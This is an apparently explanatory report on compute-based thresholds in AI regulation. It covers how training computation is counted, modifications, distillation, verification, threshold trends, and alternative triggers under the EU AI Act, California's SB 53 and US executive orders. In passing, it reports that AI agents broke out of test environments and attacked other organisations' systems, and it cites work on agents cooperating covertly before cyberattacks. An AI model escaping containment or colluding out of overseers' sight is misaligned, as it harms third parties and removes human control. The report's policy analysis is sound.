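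The hardware method covers everything the developer did on its own machines, including any unusual training technique, and reveals little about the model's design. But it cannot easily separate two jobs that shared the same chips, and it misses work done on another company's model over the internet. The architecture method can assign operations to each stage, which matters if the law excludes some stages, but it requires the developer to disclose the model's size and the amount of data, which many companies keep secret. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation but would require both figures.

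The two methods agree only roughly. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4. Some of the uncertainty comes from the hardware estimate, because utilisation varies. The architecture formula is also a simplification, although its result for Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B was only about 6% below that of a more detailed calculation.

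They would settle such differences by taking the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. In their annex, however, they recommend the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For most models the choice makes no difference. But if one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it.

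The Commission asks providers to report the amount of computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and to describe how they estimated it, including any approximations. This is more precise than either method allows. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods only approximate the amount, and suggest that reporting standards allow a margin of error.

They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. They argue that thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences, so it hardly matters whether a run used 2 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^25 operations. That is reasonable for a model far above the threshold, but less so for one close to it. If pre-training uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations and reinforcement learning uses 2 × 10^24, reinforcement learning makes up 19% of the total. A provider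 that left it out would report nothing, although the model had passed the threshold.

### Models built from other models

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. If all the earlier computation counted towards their threshold, a small firm that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a large open model would have the same duties as the company that built it. If none of it counted, there might be no one responsible for the new risks of a heavily altered model.

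The European Commission makes a modifier responsible only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the model in the example, if all 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP count, the threshold is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small one, so a fixed amount would be stricter for modifiers of large models.

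If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original developer used, the Commission instead uses a third of the threshold for the original model's class. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the amount above which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

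The substitute can be far stricter than the ordinary test. If synthetic data did not count, the example model's total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would probably not be in the systemic-risk class. A modifier that knew the total could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP before becoming responsible. One that could neither find nor estimate it would become responsible at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a ninetieth as much. The lower number depends on the threshold the Commission recently chose for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission had first proposed 10^22 FLOP.

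A company that passes the one-third line has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to be one too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself. The one-third test does not apply to the original provider, for whom every later change is part of the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding which of them made the modification.

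The Commission currently expects few modifications to pass the one-third threshold, and the evidence suggests that it is too high to cover some important ones. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original computation. They also estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on the later training that improved the model's reasoning, or about a quarter of what the earlier stages used. A company that did the same to another developer's model would stay below one third, although the result could be much more capable. The wider test of significant change might still apply, but the company would have to recognise this itself.

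SB 53 has no such fraction. Its definition of a frontier model counts computing power from both the original training run and later modifications, while its definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to modify another company's model that took 9 × 10^25 to train, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the modified model is a frontier model. The modifier can argue that it is not a frontier developer, because it used only a fifth of the threshold. A regulator could reply that the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model, which includes the original run. The modifier's reading seems closer to the phrase "the person has used".

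On that reading, the European and Californian tests can give opposite results. A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations to modify a model trained with 2 × 10^26 exceeds the European one-third threshold but not the Californian one. If it uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to modify a model trained with 5 × 10^26, it exceeds only the Californian threshold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", complicates the count further because the student can be much more capable than its own training computation would suggest. Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to train the student and to generate the teacher's answers for it, but not the computation that originally trained the teacher. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission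 also includes the original model's computation when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose. If the same method applies to the systemic-risk threshold, as the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle suggests, a provider that distilled a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to treat the small version as a model with systemic risk too.

SB 53 does not mention distillation. A student model is usually separate from the teacher and learns from its answers, so it is doubtful that training one counts as a "material modification" of the teacher. New York's legislature originally included a clause on distilled models in the RAISE Act, but the March 2026 amendment replaced the Act's text, so descriptions of the original may not reflect how New York treats such models now.

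### Adding up stages and companies

Developers can sometimes arrange their work so that no single count of computation reaches a threshold. Lawmakers respond by requiring related work to be counted together, which is called aggregation. The EU AI Act does this for the stages of training with the word "cumulative", and SB 53 does it with a clause on later modifications, so a developer cannot restart the count at each new stage.

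Computation is added up less completely across companies. Under the European Commission's guidelines, work that a contractor does on a provider's behalf counts towards the provider's model. A company that pays another to develop a model and then sells that model under its own name is the provider. When a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but has no similar rule for computation. If two affiliates train one model, the computation each uses still counts towards that model's total, but it may be unclear which of them is the frontier developer if neither passed 10^26 operations alone. A clause adding affiliates' computation together would remove the doubt. Banking law deters evasion by making it an offence to split cash deposits to avoid a report.

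### Who checks the figure

Developers calculate and declare their own totals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of checking whether reported amounts were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run. If a provider fails to notify the European Commission that a model meets the condition, the Commission has to find out for itself before it can classify the model. The provider's duties then date from the moment the model met the condition.

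Erben and colleagues distinguish between developers that report too low a number and those that report nothing. A regulator can check a declared amount by comparing the hardware and architecture estimates with each other and with a third estimate based on electricity use. The figures could come from the technical documentation that providers must already keep. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report.

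This check can catch only large errors, since honest estimates may differ by a factor of two. If the developer in the example declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25, the error would be 18%, too small to stand out. The developer also supplies all the figures, so a developer that falsified them consistently would pass.

A regulator could use cloud companies' billing records as independent evidence of the most computation a customer could have performed. The records are less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such data. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud company to confirm their computation figure.

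To find undeclared runs, a regulator needs to know who has enough chips to carry one out. Erben and colleagues discuss two sources of this information:

- Cloud companies could have to identify customers that rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering.
- Regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners, using company announcements, reports from owners and chip sellers' records of large sales.

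They add satellite images and energy data as a last resort for suspected persistent fraud. Few companies own clusters large enough to pass the threshold, so a register could be fairly short. Like the cluster reports under the 2023 US order, it would not show what the machines were used for.

A regulator could also estimate the computation from a finished model's test results, which usually improve with more computation, and question a developer whose model performed unusually well for its declared total. Such a result would be only weak evidence of a false report, because the developer might have found a more efficient method. Employees often know the real figure, and EU law already protects those who report breaches of the AI Act. Chips that securely record the computation they perform would be more reliable, but the necessary technology is not yet available.

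From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can know before training starts that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A count limited to the main run on a known cluster would be easier for outsiders to check than one that includes generating synthetic data and several later stages, but it would leave out computation that contributes to what the model can do.

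## Whether a fixed number keeps pace with AI development

Since governments first adopted thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, developers have put several times more computation into their largest models each year, so more models pass any fixed threshold. They have also learned to get better results from each operation, so a model below a threshold can match one that was above it two years earlier. A fixed threshold therefore covers too many models as training runs grow, and misses some that matter as methods improve. Raising it would reduce the number of models covered unnecessarily, but more of the models that matter would fall below it.

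### How many models will pass the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26, according to figures the paper takes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. The median forecasts therefore imply a rise of more than fivefold at the lower threshold and about fortyfold at the higher one in less than four years.

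Kumar and Manning did not simply extend the past counts. They estimated how much computation the industry would have and then divided it among models:

1. They project the total computation used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. This is a weighted average of a 6.3-fold rate, taken from training runs between 2017 and 2023, and a 3.4-fold rate, taken from an analysis of chip supply and use. The lower rate gets three times the weight, a choice they call subjective.
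2. They assume that 40% of this computation goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest goes into experiments and answering users.
3. They divide the training computation among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in earlier years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.
4. They assume that the largest run of the year takes between 5% and 50% of all training computation. They treat low shares as more likely because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale.
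5. They draw models at random in each size range until its computation runs out, then count how many are above each threshold. Repeating this with different assumptions produces the ranges.

The database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited, widely used or expensive to train. It is therefore least complete for models trained with far less compute than the largest. By 2028 these may well include models trained with 10^25 operations, so the forecast for the European threshold is more likely to be too low than too high. However, the forecast covers the whole world, and some of the models it counts will never be offered in Europe.

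The predicted growth is manageable if the only duty is to send a short notice. An increase from 30 models to 165 would mean an average of about three new notices a month, with more towards the end because Kumar and Manning expect the yearly number of new models to keep rising. But the EU Act's other duties for such models cost far more than writing a notice.

The type of company above the threshold will change too. Kumar and Manning use an estimate that chips become 1.65 times more efficient each year. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the 10^25 run that Heim and Koessler priced at about $7 million in 2024 would cost about $1 million in 2028. Small companies that could not previously afford a run at the threshold could then do so.

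### A threshold relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examine a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest run so far. They expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no upward trend. The 90% interval is 6 to 35.

A simplified version of their model shows why the number is so steady. Let T be the computation that goes into training all released models in a year, and s the share that the largest run takes, so that the largest run uses sT. About 90% of T goes into models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the average model in that group uses 40% as much computation as the largest, then

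number of models ≈ 0.9T ÷ (0.4 × sT) = 2.25 ÷ s

T cancels out, so the number depends only on how concentrated the industry is, not on how much it grows. The formula gives 15 models if the largest run takes 15% of all training computation, and four or five if it takes half.

A reporting threshold set relative to the largest training run would appeal to a regulator with a fixed budget, but developers would find it harder to know whether they have to report. Many keep the size of their runs secret, so a company planning a run may not know how large the largest one was. A regulator could solve this by publishing the threshold as a number every year, but it would first have to find out the size of the largest runs.

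A moving threshold also stops covering models that have not become any safer. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^27 operations, which puts the threshold at 10^26. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the computation used for frontier models. At that rate, the threshold would be at least 4 × 10^26 a year later, and a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer be reportable. In about a year and a half, even a new model trained with 10^27 operations would fall outside the definition.

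The EU AI Act already contains a relative test, since training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that it matches the most advanced models. A provider whose model is just above that threshold but far behind the best models can contest the classification on that basis.

### When the same capability needs less computation

Developers keep finding better training methods, better data and better model designs. As a result, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time. If it falls by a factor g each year, the time until 10^25 operations achieve what once took 10^26 is

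t = log 10 ÷ log g

With g = 3, t is about 2.1 years. With g = 6, it is only 1.3 years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until 10^25 does the work of 10^26 | Computation needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Nobody knows precisely how fast training efficiency improves. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computation needed would fall tenfold in about 2.2 years, but the interval runs from 1.4 to 3.9 years. A legislature that wanted to lower its threshold tenfold each time this happened would not know how often to do so.

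Techniques applied after pre-training also make it harder for a fixed number to keep pace. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, although the techniques might add little to the count. Even so, Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe that stage and developers fine-tune the same model many times.

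A relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run, makes this under-inclusion worse. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations this year, and the threshold is also 10^26. If training becomes three times as efficient over the next year and the largest run grows fourfold, the capability will take 3.3 × 10^25 operations and the threshold will be 4 × 10^26. A developer could then train a model with the capability using a twelfth of the computation that triggers reporting.

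How much this matters depends on whether a capability stays dangerous once it becomes cheap. Defenders may have adapted by then, for example by using equally capable models to find and repair weaknesses in software. But many more people may also be able to misuse the capability, and some harms, such as those from biological weapons, are hard to defend against however much is spent. Heim and Koessler accept that falling computation needs are a reason to lower a threshold. They also see reasons to raise it, since experience may show that models just above it pose little risk, and cheaper computation may bring in companies for which the duties are a heavy burden. They conclude that it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down.

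California's legislature anticipated this problem in the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces. The findings state that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require further legislation.

### McCandlish's statement about Claude

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, and Claude is its main product. If he is right, most of those releases were not frontier models under SB 53, and Anthropic did not have to publish transparency reports for them. The company would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above the threshold.

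The statement is the most direct evidence so far that the 10^26 threshold misses models from the companies the laws were written for, but it is hard to know how much it proves because McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. Anthropic sells models of several sizes, so "most" could refer mainly to its smaller and cheaper ones. The threshold would then be working roughly as lawmakers intended. It would be more worrying if the company's most capable models were also below 10^26, which his statement doesn't rule out.

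He also did not say how Anthropic counted. A total of 8 × 10^25 that leaves out synthetic data or reinforcement learning could exceed 10^26 once they are included. Anthropic is also not neutral, because it wants Congress to adopt a lower threshold and the statement supports its case. The lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, which is some evidence of sincerity, although it would also bring in more of its competitors' models.

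Former White House AI adviser David Sacks puts the leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This seems to conflict with McCandlish's figure, but both could be right if the largest models use about 10^27 FLOP and most of a company's other releases use far less. A relative threshold would then currently be about 10^26 FLOP and, by McCandlish's account, would also leave out most of the year's Claude models.

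### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic proposes 10^25 for large developers, a tenth of the number in the American state laws. The compute threshold is only part of its test. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, the policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would apply only to developers that train very large models and also meet one of two financial conditions:

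- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI.
- They spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft federal bill based on the framework. Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly.

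Sacks objected on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. He argued that a cutoff of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers. Large laboratories could absorb such costs more easily, so a safety law might protect them from competition.

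The objection is strong when applied to the compute threshold alone, because many start-ups can raise the few million dollars that a 10^25 run costs. The financial conditions remove most of the problem. A start-up that earns $50 million a year from AI and spends $100 million on research could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations without coming under the rules. Its research budget would have to grow tenfold before the rules applied. An independent developer would be far below either amount. EconoTimes does not report any answer from Sacks on this point.

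His objection applies better to laws without such conditions. The EU Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 regardless of what the provider earns, and the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act has no revenue or spending test, although its threshold is 10^26. California faced the same criticism in 2025. According to a July analysis by California Assembly committee staff, lawmakers added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September they had raised it to $500 million, but small developers above 10^26 still have to issue transparency reports.

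Small companies could still bear some costs indirectly. Baker Botts expects safety testing and incident reporting to shape future contracts between AI developers and their business customers, and developers may pass on part of the expense. This objection is much weaker than the claim that the rules would apply to small developers directly.

The strength of a cost objection also depends on what a covered company has to do. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that Amodei's proposals of 30 November go well beyond filing reports. They include risk assessments for training and internal use, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to improve later ones. The government could also block training in some circumstances. If a harmless model were wrongly covered, a six-week delay would cost a small company far more than filling in a form.

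The financial conditions, however, would leave out a small company whose model is efficient and dangerous, a case that California's legislature expected to need further legislation. The spending condition narrows this gap by covering a well-funded laboratory with no sales, but it would still not cover a developer with a $300 million research budget, whatever its model could do.

### The first-filter defence

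Heim and Koessler answer most criticism of compute thresholds by arguing that the number is only a first filter, and that examining each model later can correct the filter's errors.

But a later examination can correct only the error of selecting a harmless model. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the regulator does not know about it and cannot test it. Suppose developers train 200 models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. A threshold of 10^25 selects 100 models, of which nine are dangerous and 91 are harmless. A threshold of 10^26 selects 30, of which five are dangerous and 25 are harmless. With the higher threshold, the regulator examines 66 fewer harmless models but misses four more dangerous ones.

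The defence therefore works best when a low threshold triggers only a light duty, such as filing a short notice. Doctors similarly screen many people with a cheap test and give a more accurate one to those who test positive. They accept many false alarms in the first test because the second will identify them, whereas an illness the first test misses goes untreated. This approach stops working if the first test is expensive or if a positive result leads straight to surgery. Likewise, over-inclusion becomes a serious problem when passing the threshold immediately brings heavy duties.

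Heim and Koessler would allow some precautionary measures to depend on computation alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They rely partly on other laws to cover dangerous models trained with little computation. This is plausible for a specialised drug-design tool, which lawmakers can regulate through rules on chemicals or biology. It helps less with a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold because its developer found a better training method.

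The European threshold comes fairly close to being a first filter, because the Commission can also designate models that fall below it. In California, officials cannot bring a model below the 10^26 threshold under the law, even after a closer look. According to the September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, excluding such models was one of the changes that narrowed SB 53 before its passage. The threshold would be easier to defend if officials could add models below it.

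Lowering the compute threshold would not ensure that the state learns of every dangerous event. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computer systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says SB 53 sets "a high bar" for reportable incidents, so attacks that hurt nobody could go unreported even if the models were trained with far more than 10^26 operations. To learn of such attacks, the state would have to change the definition of a reportable incident, whether or not it also changed the threshold.

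### Who can change the numbers, and how fast

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which amends parts of an EU law without the full legislative process. Article 51 of the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change within three months and extend that period by another three. The threshold can move in either direction, as Kumar and Manning note, but it is still 10^25.

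The Commission could adjust the number roughly once a year, allowing at most about half a year for objections and some time for drafting and consultation. That would be fast enough even if efficiency improved sixfold a year. Choosing the new number is harder because the estimates vary so much and there are reasonable arguments for both raising and lowering it.

California's Department of Technology cannot change the 10^26 threshold. It makes recommendations in a yearly review, but the legislature may ignore them. The first review was still to come in December 2026. The Governor of California's (2025) signing announcement listed international standards among the things the department should consider, which gives it a reason to look at Europe's lower threshold.

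Earlier versions of California's rules were more flexible. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation. It would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, which Congress never did for the amount that triggers cash reports. In July 2025, SB 53 still let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to that month's California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers removed this power by September to address opponents' concerns. Letting only the legislature change the law gives companies some certainty, but it also makes the law slower to change.

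South Korea's government can change its compute threshold by amending the presidential decree, without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would allow its threshold to be raised but not lowered. This would protect companies from a sudden expansion of the law and help a regulator that receives too many reports. But if models became dangerous with less computation, the law could miss more of them each year until Congress passed another.

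After the attacks by AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules without waiting for the annual review. In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its recommendations include mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models. CalMatters' list of the main recommendations has no replacement for 10^26 as the test of which models the law covers.

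The drafters' choice of who must follow the new standards is therefore important. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties for major developers of advanced models. If the legislature used SB 53's existing definitions for the new duties, every model below 10^26 operations would be exempt, including, according to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026.

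One recommendation would give the state information that does not depend on the size of any single training run. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use for AI research. A company that trained many efficient models, each below 10^26, would still have to report how much computation it used. The legislature would have to decide which companies must file these reports, and a definition based on 10^26 would again miss companies whose runs all fall below that number.

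None of this is law yet. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and other global problems, supports the plan and explains how soon it could take effect. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 applies from January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect when the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each, but they could still have to weaken the bill to get enough votes. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

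The default timetable would be slow compared with AI development. About 27 months separate the signing of SB 53 in September 2025 from January 2028. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach at the start of that period would take about 8 × 10^24 at the end. A model trained with that much computation would fall below California's threshold even if the state lowered it to the European 10^25.

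## Triggers other than training computation

Lawmakers can require reports on a model that falls below every compute threshold by basing the duty on the company that developed it, its test results, or the chips it runs on. In 2026 a US executive order relied on tests of what models can do, and California officials recommended reports on how developers use their computing power. Such measures find cases that a count of training operations misses, but most rely on information that becomes known later than that count or is harder for an outsider to check.

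### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies instead of covering particular models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They reach this conclusion in five steps:

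1. Training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to extra computation spent on reasoning before it answered. The smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations.
2. Nobody has found a better property of models to put in its place. A trigger that named dangerous abilities directly would depend on measurements that experts still dispute.
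3. Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.
4. The leading companies change more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow changes in spending more easily than changes in training methods.
5. American law already regulates companies in industries whose products change quickly. Many rules for banks depend on the bank's size, whereas drug regulation starts from the individual drug.

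McCandlish's statement about the Claude models supports the first step, because a spending trigger would still cover a leading developer even if most of its releases were below 10^26. For the third step, Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with one model that can act on its own with great skill but lacks dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has the data. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone, and the weaker one might be far below any compute threshold.

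A company knows its research budget before the year begins, and its accounts show what it spent. Auditors already check those accounts, but they would have to separate the covered research from everything else. A search company whose engineers work on both advertising and general-purpose models would have some freedom in how it divides salary and chip costs between the two.

A law that uses spending to determine who has to report also needs a schedule or a list of events to determine when they report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies regularly disclose any major new capabilities in the models they are training, storing or deploying, and report especially risky decisions in between. This avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. To give early notice of training runs, the regular reports would also have to include the company's plans.

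A developer might try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat closely connected companies as one, and that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so any such attempt would be obvious. Using calendar years leaves a simpler loophole. A company that spent $900 million from July to December and another $900 million from January to June of the next year would be below the limit in both years if it spent little in the other months. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by using a 36-month period.

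The more serious objection is that a small or new company could train a dangerous model. The clause about planned spending covers a newcomer with a very large budget, but not one with a low-cost method. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so a company could rent the chips for fourteen such runs in a year without reaching $1 billion. Spending on staff and failed experiments would reduce that number, but California's law, which uses a compute threshold, would cover the company from its first run.

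Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this objection, but reply that even if dangerous capabilities spread widely, the companies with the most advanced systems would still create risks of their own and need their own rules. For models behind the frontier, they concede that "we do not have any very good answer". Strict controls on owning and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation, so they put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure. Their argument is a good reason to add company size to the law, but not to drop the compute threshold.

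They also consider a mixed design, in which one model above 10^26 operations brings all of the developer's risky activities under the law. California's SB 53 partly follows this design, because a single such model makes a company a frontier developer. A later proposed ballot initiative in the state based coverage on the company alone. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) wrote that it would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined by their research activity in California and their scale.

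### Tested capability

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly than looking at its training computation or its developer's budget. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. They accept that thresholds based on computation, revenue or spending are often easier to administer. A general score can also miss a specialised system with one dangerous ability, so they suggest that thresholds for particular risks could supplement it.

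Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury and national security officials to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the same process sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency makes the designation.

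The order asks developers to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. Developers can refuse. Mayer Brown notes that this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance clearance.

Such a test can be run only once training has produced something to test. Scaling laws are a poor substitute because they do not reliably predict particular skills, such as finding weaknesses in software. During training, developers can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. A checkpoint has usually not gone through the reinforcement learning that makes many skills usable, so a model that scores low at a checkpoint may score higher later. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some capabilities may have no definite level until training ends, or even after that.

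For the invented company whose run lasts from March to July, a reliable result would probably come in August, when staff are about to start using the model. That would be early enough to delay a November release but too late to make the company protect the unfinished model from theft.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a capability trigger can also discourage testing, because a company that finds a dangerous ability comes under the law. Government testing weakens this incentive because the company does not control the result, but under a voluntary order the company can still withhold the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in the order: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

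Officials also cannot first learn of a training run through a capability trigger. They have to hear of it through another trigger or from a developer who reports it voluntarily.

### What secrecy does to a company's duty

The order did not define a covered frontier model. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced its framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it to the public. A developer can work out from a few planning figures whether a run will pass 10^26 operations, but not whether the resulting model will meet a secret benchmark.

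Under the order, however, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. The answer may come after most of the money has been spent, and because it concerns one model, it gives the company only a rough idea of how the government would treat its next one. A newcomer would have to guess which models qualify, while a large developer that asks often would gradually learn this from the answers.

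Publishing the tests could show attackers which techniques worry the government most, and could let a developer train its model to score just below the limit. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that a developer should be able to predict before a run ends whether its model will face review. She compares the benchmark with export controls, which for decades have used published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. Officials could likewise publish a simple limit on computation or capability so that developers know when a review is possible, and use the classified tests to decide.

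Secrecy does less harm while the scheme is voluntary, since a company that misjudges its position breaks no law. De Mooy doubts that it is voluntary in practice. She writes that in the order's first two months, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks, and an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. If Congress later attached penalties to the designation, it would be fairest for the duty to start on the day the government notified the developer. No company could then break the law unknowingly, but the government would again have to find the model first.

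### Computation spent on running models

Users of a deployed model can get better results by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or work with many copies of itself. This computation, called inference, does not count toward the training total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US order of 2023 and the UK's emerging rules, and found that none attached any duty to inference.

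In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one attempt might take only 10^24 if it can make many attempts. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the reasoning method to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency in a 2024 lecture. He was describing his own company's technique, and the gain surely varies with the task, but even a small part of it would take a capable model below the threshold.

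The computation needed to run a model is easy to estimate. Producing or reading a token takes one forward pass, so the total is about 2 × N × the number of tokens, where N is again the number of parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters, this comes to 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Two invented cases show how hard it would be to set a threshold:

- A popular service processes 5 trillion tokens a day. It uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP daily and passes 10^26 in 25 days.
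- A criminal group runs 1,000 copies of the same model to attack a bank, and each copy processes 10 million tokens. The whole attack takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of what the service uses in a day.

A threshold on total inference would mostly identify popular products. A threshold per customer or task would be more useful, but the company would have to recognise that thousands of separate requests belong together, and attackers could spread them over many accounts. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

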